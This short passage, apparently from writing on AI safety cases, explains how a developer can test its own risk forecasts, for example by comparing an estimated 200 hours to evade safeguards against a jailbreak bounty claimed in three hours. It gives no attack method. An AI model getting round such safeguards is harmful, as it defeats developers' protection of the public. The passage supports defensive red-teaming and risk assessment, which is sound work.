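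A developer can check some of its own forecasts. If its safety case estimates that evading the safeguards takes 200 hours and somebody claims the jailbreak bounty after three hours, the estimate was wrong, and the developer should recalculate the risk before anyone tries to cause harm. The number of attempts to cause harm and the damage from a successful one are much harder to check, because good data on either becomes available only after harm has been done.
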